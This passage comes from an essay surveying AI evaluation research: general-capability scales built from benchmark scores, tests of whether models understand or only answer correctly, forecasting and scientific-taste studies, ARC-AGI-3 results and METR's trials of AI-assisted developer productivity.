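Ho and colleagues later used 1,324 scores to place models and benchmarks on a single scale. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, their version of the item response formula predicts scores of about 17% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The prediction errors followed a pattern, with Anthropic's Claude models doing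 better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, and Google's Gemini models doing the opposite.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated index based on this method. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to an IQ, because statistical assumptions determine the size of a step on both scales. GPT-5's score of 2.65 therefore doesn't mean that it is 66% more capable than GPT-4, which scored 1.60. The index also depends on choices about the data. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would count twice, even though no model's answers had changed.

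### Two unrelated skills and one strong factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two reasons why one number might fit benchmark scores so well. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

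Model size can create the same illusion. Imagine eight models, four small and four large, with scores for translation and arithmetic.

| Size | Translation | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 20% |
| Small | 20% | 40% |
| Small | 40% | 20% |
| Small | 40% | 40% |
| Large | 60% | 60% |
| Large | 60% | 80% |
| Large | 80% | 60% |
| Large | 80% | 80% |

Translation scores don't predict arithmetic scores among the small models or among the large ones. But across all eight models, the correlation is 0.8, and one factor accounts for 90% of the variation. A researcher who didn't know the models' sizes might conclude that translation and arithmetic draw on the same ability. The factor would predict scores well across this group, but not among models of equal size.

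The essay found a second pattern in real scores, much weaker than the general one. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks on a computer but bad at vision and mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models. The essay takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming and this hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

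### Taking size out of the scores

Kearns tried to separate size from capability using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, ranging from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when Kearns subtracted the score predicted by each model's size. Size explains some of the general factor, but models that do well for their size on one task still tend to do well on others.

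Some of that remaining correlation may come from the data. Kearns measured a model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it, but developers can train models of the same size on very different amounts of text. Kearns also kept nearly every model on the leaderboard, including the kind of near-duplicates that Ilić and Gignac had removed, and near-duplicates will have similar strengths.

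The full method first stretches the scores near the top and bottom of the range:

stretched score = log((score − c) / (1 − score))

where c is the score from blind guessing. On a task with two options, c is 0.5, so scores of 55%, 75% and 95% become −2.2, 0 and 2.2. Without stretching, a small gain near the ceiling looks trivial even when it took a much larger model to achieve it. The method then treats each capability as the sum of an effect of size and an individual deviation. Finally, it explains each task's scores by a mixture of five capabilities plus an error specific to the task, such as confusing wording.

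An ordinary factor analysis of the same data had produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that tasks share. Kearns's method produced three substantial factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. The third was strongest on tasks that require tracking many steps, and only the largest models scored high on it. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusory stand-in for model size. But stretching the scores without including size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). The stretching split the dominant factor, so this comparison doesn't show that the factor reflected model size.

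To test his method's predictions, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how those capabilities relate to the missing task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that also uses scores from other tasks and 3.561 for predictions from model size alone. Scores on other tasks clearly help, but Kearns's advantage over the existing method is much less certain. His method was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.637), and 70% of it comes from a single task about working out when someone was free.

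Even a perfect adjustment for size might remove too much. If larger models are better at translation and arithmetic because size gives them a general ability to find patterns, then subtracting the effect of size also subtracts part of that ability. Similarly, adjusting chess ratings for hours of practice would remove much of what makes a player good. Observational data can't show whether this is true of models, but developers could test it by training a model only on arithmetic and checking whether its translation improves.

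### Good at contest mathematics, bad at kiwis

Mitchell argues that in people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks, but that this isn't true of AI. Someone who can solve contest algebra problems can almost certainly add up a shopping bill, because people learn arithmetic first and use it every day. A model's training doesn't have to follow that order.

Her example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. The models they tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals. A child who could solve the original would sometimes be fooled too, but a teacher would be surprised if the added detail fooled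 an adult with a mathematics degree.

The correlations between benchmarks seem to contradict Mitchell. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or programming, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The analysis's methods section swaps these two figures.) Human mental tests usually correlate less strongly.

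As Epoch AI acknowledges, differences in the models' release dates inflate the correlations, because a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model at nearly everything. A user choosing among the latest models faces a much narrower range of ability. In a group with 40% of the original spread, a correlation of 0.73 would fall to about 0.39 under the formula for range restriction.

High correlations are also compatible with uneven ability. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on contest mathematics, and 40%, 55% and 70% on word problems with irrelevant details. The correlation is perfect, yet every model does worse on the problems that people find easier. A single factor can therefore determine which model is better, even though the order of difficulty can differ between models and people. This means that models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have jagged abilities,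 although the ADeLe Team, which developed a rival approach, calls it inconsistent to accept both claims.

Mitchell is therefore right that success on a hard task is weaker evidence of success on an easier one for a model than for a person. But a model that beats another on several benchmarks will probably also beat it on the next, particularly if the better model is much newer.

### Rating the questions instead

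An evaluator who wants to predict where a model will fail needs to know what each question requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales for this purpose. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover kinds of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. The researchers left out some human abilities, such as processing speed, that aren't very informative about machines.

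Each scale runs from 0, for a question that makes no such demand, to 5 or more. In one classic puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test taker has to say where Sally will look. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

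To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, and plot the model's success rate at each level of demand. Its ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40, but the ability would stay at 4.3, because the success rate at each level wouldn't change.

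A model's profile also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, and a model could have one even if no others existed. An IQ requires a comparison group, and values on Epoch AI's index can shift when new models or benchmarks are added to the calculation.

The profile can help explain failures. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. For 15 models, a program that used the demand ratings predicted success on questions from unfamiliar tasks with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. For new questions from familiar tasks, the range was 0.78 to 0.88. Much of the performance that looks erratic is therefore predictable if the questions are described well enough.

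The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with those they did measure. The best overlap was 40%, and nine benchmarks had none. A benchmark got credit for an ability only if it had enough questions at every level of demand. That standard is strict, but a test made entirely of difficult logic problems can't show the level at which a weaker model starts to fail.

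The researchers chose the 18 scales in advance, so good predictions show that the scales are useful, not that models contain 18 separate abilities. The ADeLe Team reports that the initial choice of scales matters less than checking how well they predict. The top category covers everything from level 5 upwards, so a question that takes a graduate student an afternoon could get the same rating as one that takes a research group a decade. This makes the present scales least informative about the strongest models.

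## Can a test tell understanding from correct answers?

Even a good rating of a question's difficulty doesn't show whether someone who answered it understood why the answer is right. The Greek mathematician Diophantus noticed that 5 is a sum of two squares (2² + 1²), that 13 is another (3² + 2²), and that their product, 65, is one too (7² + 4²). The same is true of any two sums of two squares, because

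(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

A student can prove this by multiplying out both sides and still have no idea where the right-hand side came from.

*Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) gives a second proof that explains the formula. It uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. Multiplying a + bi by a − bi gives a² + b², the *norm* of a + bi. The norm of a product is the product of the norms. Multiplying a + bi by c + di gives (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, so the puzzling terms in the formula, ac − bd and ad + bc, are the two parts of that product.

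A student who understands this can adapt it. Suppose an examiner asks whether the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b² also has that form. The student can replace i with a square root of −2 and find that it does. For example, 3 is 1² + 2 × 1², 11 is 3² + 2 × 1², and their product, 33, is 1² + 2 × 4². A student who had only memorized the first formula would probably be stuck.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

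Avigad argues that understanding a piece of mathematics means having abilities such as justifying each step of a proof, rediscovering the proof and finding others like it. He doesn't expect a complete list of abilities for any concept, since a teacher who says that a child understands numbers means something different from a number theorist who says it of a colleague. He also thinks that a theory of understanding can set aside how a brain or a computer produces the abilities. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) makes the related point about AI that understanding often implies knowing how to do something. On this view, a test can measure understanding, and people and machines can take the same test.

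Other philosophers think that no set of answers could settle the matter. In 1980, John Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who follows a rule book to answer written questions in Chinese, without understanding a word of the language. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers are. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass any test made of such conversations just by looking up the replies, so he concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers.

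Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean, because meaning connects language to things outside it. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. When an islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it knows nothing about sticks or bears. Any current chatbot will give sensible advice about the bear, so the argument has failed as a prediction about chatbots. Bender and Koller can still defend it as a claim about what counts as meaning, by replying that the chatbot's advice comes from people who had seen sticks.

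These arguments show that correct answers don't logically guarantee understanding, but Block's machine isn't much of a practical worry for examiners, because nobody can build a machine that stores every sensible conversation. If a conversation has 100 words and ten different words would make sense at each point, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. However, a model could store the answers to most of the questions that examiners like to ask, so test designers look for questions whose answers it can't have stored.

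### The same problem in different words

One way to test for understanding is to change a question's surface details but keep its structure. The Apple researchers behind the kiwi problem also took 100 problems from GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark, and wrote 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Only the arithmetic in the solution changes. The researchers reported that 25 models did consistently worse on the new versions, and took this as a sign that the models' logical reasoning was limited.

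Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. With only 100 original problems, a model that scores 80% on them has a standard error of four points, so a drop of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which accounted for half of the remaining cases. The decline across so many models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have easy numbers, every model would do worse on the new versions. But the re-analysis didn't cover problems with irrelevant details, such as the one about kiwis. Some models' accuracy had fallen by as much as 65% on those problems.

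*ReverseMath* (2026) makes a bigger change by swapping what the question gives and what it asks for. In a reversed kiwi problem, the solver knows that Oliver picked 190 kiwis in all, with 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, and has to find Friday's number. Someone who understands the situation can subtract 58 from 190 and see that the remaining 132 is three times Friday's number, so the answer is 44. Someone who has memorized the steps for the original problem has to work out new ones.

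Correct answers to yes-or-no questions are particularly weak evidence of understanding. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) asks models whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, and notes that a model can score deceptively well by saying yes too often. A model that says yes must therefore also give values that satisfy every condition, which software can check.

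The most thorough of these tests, described in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026), turned the same 100 school problems into 4,473 questions, with alterations such as paraphrases, spelling mistakes and irrelevant sentences at up to five levels of severity. A model "collapses" at the first level where its accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the original problems. The stronger models among the four handled changes of wording, spelling and layout well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did not collapse when given irrelevant material that made GPT-4o mini collapse.

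All four models' performance fell sharply when the prompt included contradictory instructions, and all did badly on problems with an impossible premise, such as a baker who sells 30 loaves from a batch of 20. They usually calculated an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility, although they were good at identifying problems that left out essential information. The contradictory instructions may test how models follow instructions more than what they understand, since a model that can do the sum may still give the wrong answer because it followed an instruction in the prompt.

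The kiwi failures date from 2024, and Golsefid's four models from 2024 and 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable, and some have solved problems nobody had solved before. But they may still handle impossible premises badly. Some of them often guessed in Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, and calculating the baker's remaining loaves is a similar mistake.

### Defining a concept and using it

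*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that short exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. The paper calls a set of questions a *keystone* if a person can answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept. If models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, a model might answer every keystone question correctly without understanding the concept. The paper calls this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

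The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When the models then had to use the concepts they had correctly defined, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved writing a new example and 40% of those that involved editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

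The paper also gives a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 for judging whether an example fits the concept, which means the models were wrong on about 28% of examples. The researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

In a further test, models wrote an example of a concept and then judged, in a separate conversation, whether it was one. The "incoherence" score, which is also double the rate of contradiction, averaged 0.22. Ordinary slips could explain that average. A model that is right 95% of the time at each step will contradict itself 9.5% of the time and score 0.19. Slips that rare can't explain GPT-4o's score of 0.64, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored only 0.03.

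More recent evidence suggests that the gap between stating and using knowledge depends heavily on the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can apply what they know about other people's beliefs. In one benchmark, a typical story has a shopper pick up a sealed tube of crisps that have gone mouldy. A Llama model correctly answered 99.4% of questions about what the people in these stories know, but only 27.5% of those about what they would do or whether they had acted reasonably. Guessing between the two options would score about 50%. The model often answered as if the shopper could see through the tube. The gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across models on this benchmark, but was never above 8.5 points on another. On a third, one model was better at applying its knowledge than at stating it. Several ways of helping the models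 closed part of the gap, which suggests they had at least some ability that the standard test did not detect.

### People who fail the same tests

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their tasks to people. They give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but people often can't apply a concept they can state. Many physics students can recite Newton's third law, that two objects push on each other equally hard, yet many of the same students say that a lorry pushes harder than a small car when the two collide. A definition is therefore a poor keystone for people too, at least in physics. The researchers anticipated part of this objection and also required several correct uses of the concept, but the models' later answers were only modestly better.

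Children also calculate answers to impossible questions. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them combined the numbers to get an age. The pupils surely knew that the number of animals doesn't determine the captain's age, but they had learned that school problems always have an answer that uses the numbers given.

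Wording affects experts' answers too. Suppose that 1% of women have a disease, and that a test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Most people greatly overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive result is ill. The question is easier in whole numbers. Of 1,000 women, 10 are ill, and 8 of them test positive. So do 99 of the 990 healthy women. That makes 107 positive results, of which 8, or about 7%, are correct. When Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave doctors problems like this in 1998, the doctors got 10% right when the problems used percentages and 46% right when they used whole numbers.

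This result doesn't show that the doctors fail to understand disease, so one wrong answer to a reworded question shouldn't count as proof that a model understands nothing. A fairer test would give people and models the same altered questions and compare how much each group's accuracy falls. It could also check whether a model given a hint accepts the right answer and applies the method to a new problem, as doctors usually do after seeing the problem in whole numbers.

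### Languages that nobody speaks

A test designer can go further and make up the subject matter. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages in English, without giving examples, and asked models to write in them. Their paper's title, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, refers to a 2021 paper by Bender and others that compared language models to parrots that string words together by probability. Zimmerman and colleagues tested an extreme version of that idea, that models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to appear together. If that were true, models should fail when asked to write text unlike anything they have seen.

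The first language was made of pairs of letters that are rare in English. Models might use these pairs just because they had appeared in the prompt, so the researchers also gave the models the list of pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. The rare pairs typically made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's English stories and 57% in its stories in the new language.

A harder task was to translate between two invented systems. In the first, the ending -qw marks the past, -jx the present and -kz the future. In the second, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future, so a model that copies an ending changes the tense. There were about 15 rules in all, including some for word order and family relationships. In the most difficult version, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 means the output closely matches the correct answer, the typical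 score in that version was 0.65 for Qwen3 when it reasoned before answering, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for two other models. Qwen3 sometimes got the whole translation exactly right.

The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts. The models are therefore very unlikely to have memorized the answers, and the extreme form of the parrot idea is wrong. Zimmerman and colleagues say that the models sometimes form abstractions based on what an instruction means, but don't claim that the models understand as people do. The tested models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones can probably do better.

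Searle could accept all of these results. The models followed English rules for handling an invented language, much as the person in his room follows English rules for handling Chinese. But that person has to understand English to follow the rules. The experiment is better evidence that models understand English instructions than that they understand the languages they produced.

### Judging which ideas matter

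One of the abilities mathematicians and scientists value most is telling which ideas are worth pursuing. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by showing models the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and asking which had more citations. Each model saw every pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%, and a much smaller model that the researchers trained on such comparisons scored 82.7%. The trained model did equally well on papers published after its training data ended.

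*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model might get such scores by recognizing famous authors or fashionable topics. Tong and colleagues checked for this with pairs that shared an author or a topic, and their training still improved the predictions. But fashion affects the citations themselves. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) points out that what researchers consider important is more arbitrary than they like to admit. Citations can also come late. Avigad describes Bernhard Riemann's definition of the complex zeta function as an achievement in its own right, because it made a proof of the prime number theorem possible. Riemann published the definition in 1859 and the proof came in 1896, so a five-year citation count would have missed much of its value.

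Researchers can avoid citations by asking models to predict events. For *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and wrote up to four kinds of question about each. Six models had to predict whether an advance would happen by a certain date, choose which of four methods would achieve it, propose a method, and predict when the advance would become public. The table shows GPT-5.4's results for events after its training data ended.

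| Task | GPT-5.4 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | 49.1% | 50% by guessing, 57% by always saying no |
| Which of four methods will work? | 79.2% | 25% by guessing |
| Propose a method | 5.0 out of 10 | 3.3 to 4.2 for the other models |
| When will it be public? | 9.5 months too late on average | 5 to 36 months too late for the other models |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models can reason about known science but are poor at forecasting. The result on methods is impressive, though, and the yes-or-no result may reflect the questions more than the models' ability. The false versions were altered descriptions of real findings. GPT-5.4 answered no to a very specific finding about painkillers in mice, reasoning that so narrow a claim was unlikely to come true by the deadline. That is sensible because most narrow predictions fail, but this one came from a published paper. GPT-5.4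 also scored only about 50% on events from before its training data ended. It could have read about those events, so the low score is a reason to doubt that the test measures forecasting.

People scored 73% on yes-or-no questions about a sample of 100 advances in AI, while GPT-4o scored 52.5%. Both had the same background material, so the questions weren't impossible. But the people answered after many of the events had happened. The researchers told them to skip any they recognized, though half-remembered news could still have helped them. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, and nobody compared people with GPT-5.4. Predicting whether a result will appear is different from judging whether it matters.

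Proposing ideas is another separate ability. *GIANTS* (2026) gives a model the earlier papers that a discovery built on and asks for the discovery's main insight. In Darwin's case, the model would receive Malthus's essay and Gould's report on the birds. This tests whether a model can combine the right sources, but not whether it would have found them. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists judge AI-generated ideas based on the scientists' own papers. They state their conclusion in the title, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. Scientists are well placed to assess ideas in their own field, but they might undervalue an idea that departs from the one they chose to pursue.

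### Looking inside the model

Researchers can partly investigate Block's question about how a machine produces its answers. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any indication that there was a board. They found that the model's internal activity recorded which squares were occupied and by which player. A pattern inside a model might have no effect on what it does, so they edited the record, and the model's next moves changed to fit the edited board. The model's good moves alone couldn't have shown whether it kept track of the board or relied on memorized sequences.

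Evidence from inside a model can also contradict the model's own account of how it reached an answer. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59 by estimating the answer and working out the last digit in parallel. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. A correct explanation is therefore better evidence that a model can explain a method than that it used the method. Outsiders often can't even see all of a model's written reasoning. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) notes that many companies show only summaries, and that GPT-5's summaries often left out most of the reasoning.

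A wrong answer alone can't show whether a model misread a school math word problem or made an arithmetic mistake. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) divides the solution of a word problem into stages and uses *patching*, in which researchers copy internal activity from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly but fails when someone adds an irrelevant sentence. If copying the activity from one stage of the successful run into the failed run corrects the answer, the added sentence probably caused the error at or before that stage.

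Evidence from inside a model still has to be combined with tests of ability. Researchers called the pattern in the Othello model a record of the board because it helped the model to play. Researchers also need access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give for their best models. Even a complete map of the mechanism would not persuade Searle, because his argument grants that we know exactly how the Chinese room works.

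### What an examiner can test now

An examiner can now test a good deal of what Avigad means by understanding. For the theorem about sums of two squares, software can check each step of a proof, and a new variant, such as the one with a² + 2b², shows whether the candidate can adapt the idea. The examiner should also include a case where the idea fails, such as the same claim for sums of three squares. Both 3 (1² + 1² + 1²) and 5 (2² + 1² + 0²) are sums of three squares, but their product, 15, is not. A candidate who understands why the theorem works for two squares will doubt the claim for three and look for a counterexample, while one who has only learned that the theorem is true will probably try to prove the claim.

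It is harder to test whether the candidate would have thought of using i, because the examiner would have to find a useful idea that the candidate hasn't already read about. Some tests measure whether someone can recognize a valuable idea, but they are scored against citations or published results, which are imperfect measures of value. No test of answers can show whether a machine has the experience that some philosophers think understanding requires, but someone who only wants a proof adapted to a new case doesn't need to know that.

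## Do benchmark scores predict work that depends on experience?

An exam question that asks for a proof can fit everything the candidate needs on one page, but few jobs are like that. A programmer who has worked on a project for five years knows why an odd piece of code is there, what broke the last time somebody removed it, and which colleague will object to a change. Nobody has written most of this down, so a benchmark can't easily include it. A model with an excellent score might therefore do the programmer's job badly.

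### What experience can a model have?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, including textbooks, scientific papers, computer code and discussions of code. This is more like study than experience, because the model doesn't act and see the results. Written accounts also leave things out, as the British teams discovered when they tried to build a laser from journal articles. But the text contains millions of reports of failed attempts and how people fixed them, far more than one person could collect in a career.

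Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the model on its own attempts at tasks. A model learning to program writes code, testing software runs it, and the result changes the model. This is experience in the ordinary sense, although mostly in artificial settings with automatic marking.

Training usually ends before customers can use the model. After that, the model can learn only from its input, such as the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the notes it has written for itself. An employee who discovers on Monday that a test fails whenever two people run it at the same time would remember this on Tuesday, but a model could use that information on Tuesday only if it had made a note and then read it.

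David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from its own actions is what AI most lacks. Developers are running out of good human text, and a system that imitates people can't go far beyond what people already know. They therefore want agents that learn from the consequences of their actions over months or years, not just within one conversation. They also want rewards to be based on real results, such as how a cake tastes to the people who eat it, instead of on an expert's opinion of the recipe.

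Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then produced 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. AlphaProof shows how quickly a machine can gain experience when software can check its attempts. But the claim that imitation can't go far is probably too strong, since a model might find something new by combining two papers when no one person has read both.

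Training has since moved a long way in this direction, though unevenly. Developers now train leading models on huge numbers of programming and mathematics tasks that software can mark. These fields meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, which are reliable clues and quick, clear feedback. A management decision whose result takes three years to appear provides too little feedback for this method, whether a person or a model makes it. Models also mostly still lack the long working life that Silver and Sutton describe, because they typically learn from a vast number of separate attempts and then stop training.

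### Measuring how fast a learner learns

Someone who becomes good at chess after 50 games has a talent that someone who needed 50,000 games may not have, even if their ratings are now the same. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that benchmarks miss this difference. A developer can raise a model's skill at almost any task by adding training data, or by building the answer into the program. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills instead. Leaving out the weights for how much each task matters and how likely each course of training is, his formula is

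efficiency = average over tasks of [difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Difficulty here means how much the task demands beyond what the learner has already encountered. Suppose three programs reach the same level at a new game with a difficulty of 12, so an ordinary benchmark would give them the same score. The first started with 2 units of relevant knowledge and needed 1 unit of experience, so its efficiency is 12/(2 + 1), or 4. The second started with the same knowledge but needed 10 units of experience, so its efficiency is 12/(2 + 10), or 1. The third needed no experience because its programmers had built in 12 units of knowledge about the game, and its efficiency is also 1.

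In theory, prior knowledge can be measured in bits of information, but the amount depends on the length of the shortest program that can solve a task, which nobody can calculate in general. Chollet's tests therefore try to hold prior knowledge constant. They rely only on *core knowledge*, such as simple counting and the idea that objects continue to exist, which nearly everyone has from early childhood.

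The latest of these tests, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions or words. The player has to work out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored below 1% in March. The score depends on whether the player wins and how many actions the player needs, so it roughly measures how much experience the player needed.

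### From under 1% to 99.9%

ARC Prize, the organization that runs the ARC-AGI-3 tests, studied 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 playing the games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43% and Opus 4.7 a score of 0.18%. In a common failure, a model learned what an action did but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored as high as 99.9% on the test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its results also show how much a model's experience depends on its memory. At the maximum effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6% when the surrounding software also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. The model and the games were the same, so better memory of its own play raised its score by about 36 percentage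 points.

ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra at maximum effort and with the better memory used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. On average, it used about half as many. The median excludes people who got stuck, so the comparison, if anything, understates Astra's advantage. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than AI.

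Astra was less efficient with money. That run cost $17,332, while people received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. At that rate, the same amount would pay for more than 1,300 attempts, far more than the number of games in the test.

An action count also covers only part of the denominator of Chollet's formula, because it leaves out everything Astra learned in training, which may have included many other games. The people had decades of experience handling objects and perhaps years of playing video games, so neither they nor Astra started with core knowledge alone. The result therefore shows that Astra needs very little experience of a new game, but not that it has needed little experience overall.

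In a version of the test where Astra could run code, its play looked a lot like learning on the job. In one maze game, it first wrote a program to find its way around. It later added programs to fight guards, predict where patrols would move, and check its predictions against what happened. But human players had only about ten minutes per game, and the rules of a game never change. ARC Prize itself says the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

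A closer test would be to give an agent 100 tasks from one company, in the order they came up, and let it keep notes. A second copy of the same model would do the same tasks but start each one with no notes from earlier tasks. If the first copy was no better than the second by the hundredth task, it would have gained nothing useful from its experience. If it was much better, a score from an isolated task would underestimate how useful the model could become.

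### A trial with experienced programmers

Researchers can also compare scores with work directly. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who maintain open-source software, which anyone can read and improve. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. One of them, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, which reproduces most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

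The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. The best models of the time could solve about half the problems on a leading benchmark of real programming problems, so anyone who relied on that score would have expected AI to help.

The developers' experience probably explains part of the slowdown, which was larger on tasks they knew more about. A maintainer who already knows which of a thousand files contains a fault might fix it in 20 minutes, but take 25 minutes to explain the problem to a model, wait for its answer and correct the result. A newcomer who would have needed two hours might save most of that time with the same model. Sixteen developers are too few to settle how large the effect was, and a different group might have given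 quite a different result.

### Why nobody wants to work without AI

The models soon got better, and METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. The METR (2026) update reports that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and that new participants took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, and METR considers the results unreliable because developers had become so reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

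A few missing tasks can have a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. The true saving is 34%, but if the developer submits only the first seven, the measured saving will be 10%. METR therefore thinks its figures are probably too low.

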